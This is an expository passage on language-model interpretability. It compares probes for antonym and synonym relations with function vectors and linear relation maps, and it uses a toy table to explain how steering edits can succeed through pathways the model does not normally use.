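A probe for word relations is meant to find a label in the model's activations for a given pair of words, such as one that marks *hot* and *cold* as opposites. Function vectors and linear relation maps concern how the model produces *cold* when given *hot* and a request for its opposite.

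In the second case, the information "antonym" comes from the request, so it is present before the model has seen or produced a second word, whatever the first word is. A probe that detected it would be detecting the task, not the relation between two words. Diera and Scherp's prompts, such as "Consider A and B together", contain no such request, so their probe's 98% accuracy on antonyms must come from something else.

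A model could produce a word's opposite without being able to tell whether two given words are opposites, and the reverse is also possible. It could produce *cold* from a memorised phrase but have no way to classify an unfamiliar pair. It could also classify *giant* and *dwarf* as opposites by detecting that they differ only in size, yet be unable to produce one word from the other.

A researcher can turn a producing map into a recogniser. Let x be the activation of the first word and g(y) the output vector of a candidate answer y. The map's score for that answer is

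g(y)·(Wx + b) = g(y)ᵀWx + g(y)·b

The first term is a bilinear probe, and the second depends only on the candidate. A high score means that y is the word the map would produce. But the researcher does this calculation, and the model may never do it when it reads two words side by side. Using a recogniser to produce a word takes more work, because it requires checking every candidate in the vocabulary.

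The success of the antonym vector therefore doesn't confirm an antonym probe, and the weakness of the synonym vector doesn't count against a synonym probe. To connect them, a researcher could exchange their directions:

- Add the antonym function vector while the model is judging two unrelated words, and see whether it now calls them opposites.
- Add the probe's antonym direction at the end of "The word hot means", and see whether the model continues with *cold*.

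Like the erasure test, the first test needs a question about similar meanings, to check that the vector doesn't only make "yes" more likely. A better use of the method would be to extract a function vector for the judging task itself. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) applies function vectors to a related problem, understanding sentences with a negation.

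Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, come closer to steering the label a model gives a pair. Their prompts describe small scenes, such as a dog to the left of a cat. The probe maps the activations to a space where the distance between two items indicates whether they are related, and the direction from one to the other indicates how. The team converts a relation's direction back into a vector, adds it to the activation of the correct answer, and reports that this shifts the model's predictions. The probe scored near zero on versions of Llama with random weights.

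Here, though, the prompt states every relation, and the model only has to keep track of them. The design also suits hypernymy better than synonymy or antonymy because, like a difference probe, it works poorly for symmetric relations. The researchers did not give the sibling relation, which is also symmetric, its own direction.

### Pathways the model does not normally use

Steering can succeed through a route that plays no part in the model's ordinary behaviour. Suppose an activation contains two numbers. The first, p, is 1 for antonyms and −1 for synonyms, but later layers ignore it. The second, q, is always 0 on ordinary text, although later layers would respond to it. The model really gets its answer from a, a number at another position, and computes

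score = a + 2q

A positive score means "opposites".

| Input | p | q | a | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Synonyms | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Synonyms, after adding (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Synonyms, after adding (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Synonyms, after adding (0, 1) | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The direction (1, 1) passes both tests, since p + q separates antonyms from synonyms perfectly and editing along this direction reverses the answer. Yet the model normally uses neither p nor q. The probe works because of p and the edit works because of q, which we can discover only by adding each separately.

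Makelov, Lange and Nanda raised this objection in 2023 and called such results an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under that definition, and that the cases found in practice came from how Makelov's team trained and evaluated its edits. Whichever side is right about the definition, a researcher can check whether the part of an edit that changes the answer also differs between antonyms and synonyms in the unedited model, and q in the example fails this check.

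The objection is strongest when researchers search for the direction that changes the model's output most. It applies less to function vectors, which are averages of the attention heads' actual outputs on antonym prompts. It still applies to some extent, because Todd's team adds up outputs from heads in different layers and inserts the total at a single layer, where the model would not normally have all of them at once.

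Linear relation maps have a different safeguard. They use derivatives, which measure what later layers would respond to, and in the example the derivative is 0 for p and 2 for q. Inverting the map would therefore produce an edit along q that always works. But the map would predict the same answer for every ordinary pair, because q never varies, so its faithfulness would be poor. A direction like q therefore can't easily explain a map that scores well on both faithfulness and causality, as the antonym map did.

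Causality was higher than faithfulness for most relations, and sometimes much higher (0.89 against 0.44 for the country a city is in). Hernandez and colleagues take this to mean that a rough linear approximation is often good enough for an edit to work. But some of those edits may have worked through routes like q instead.
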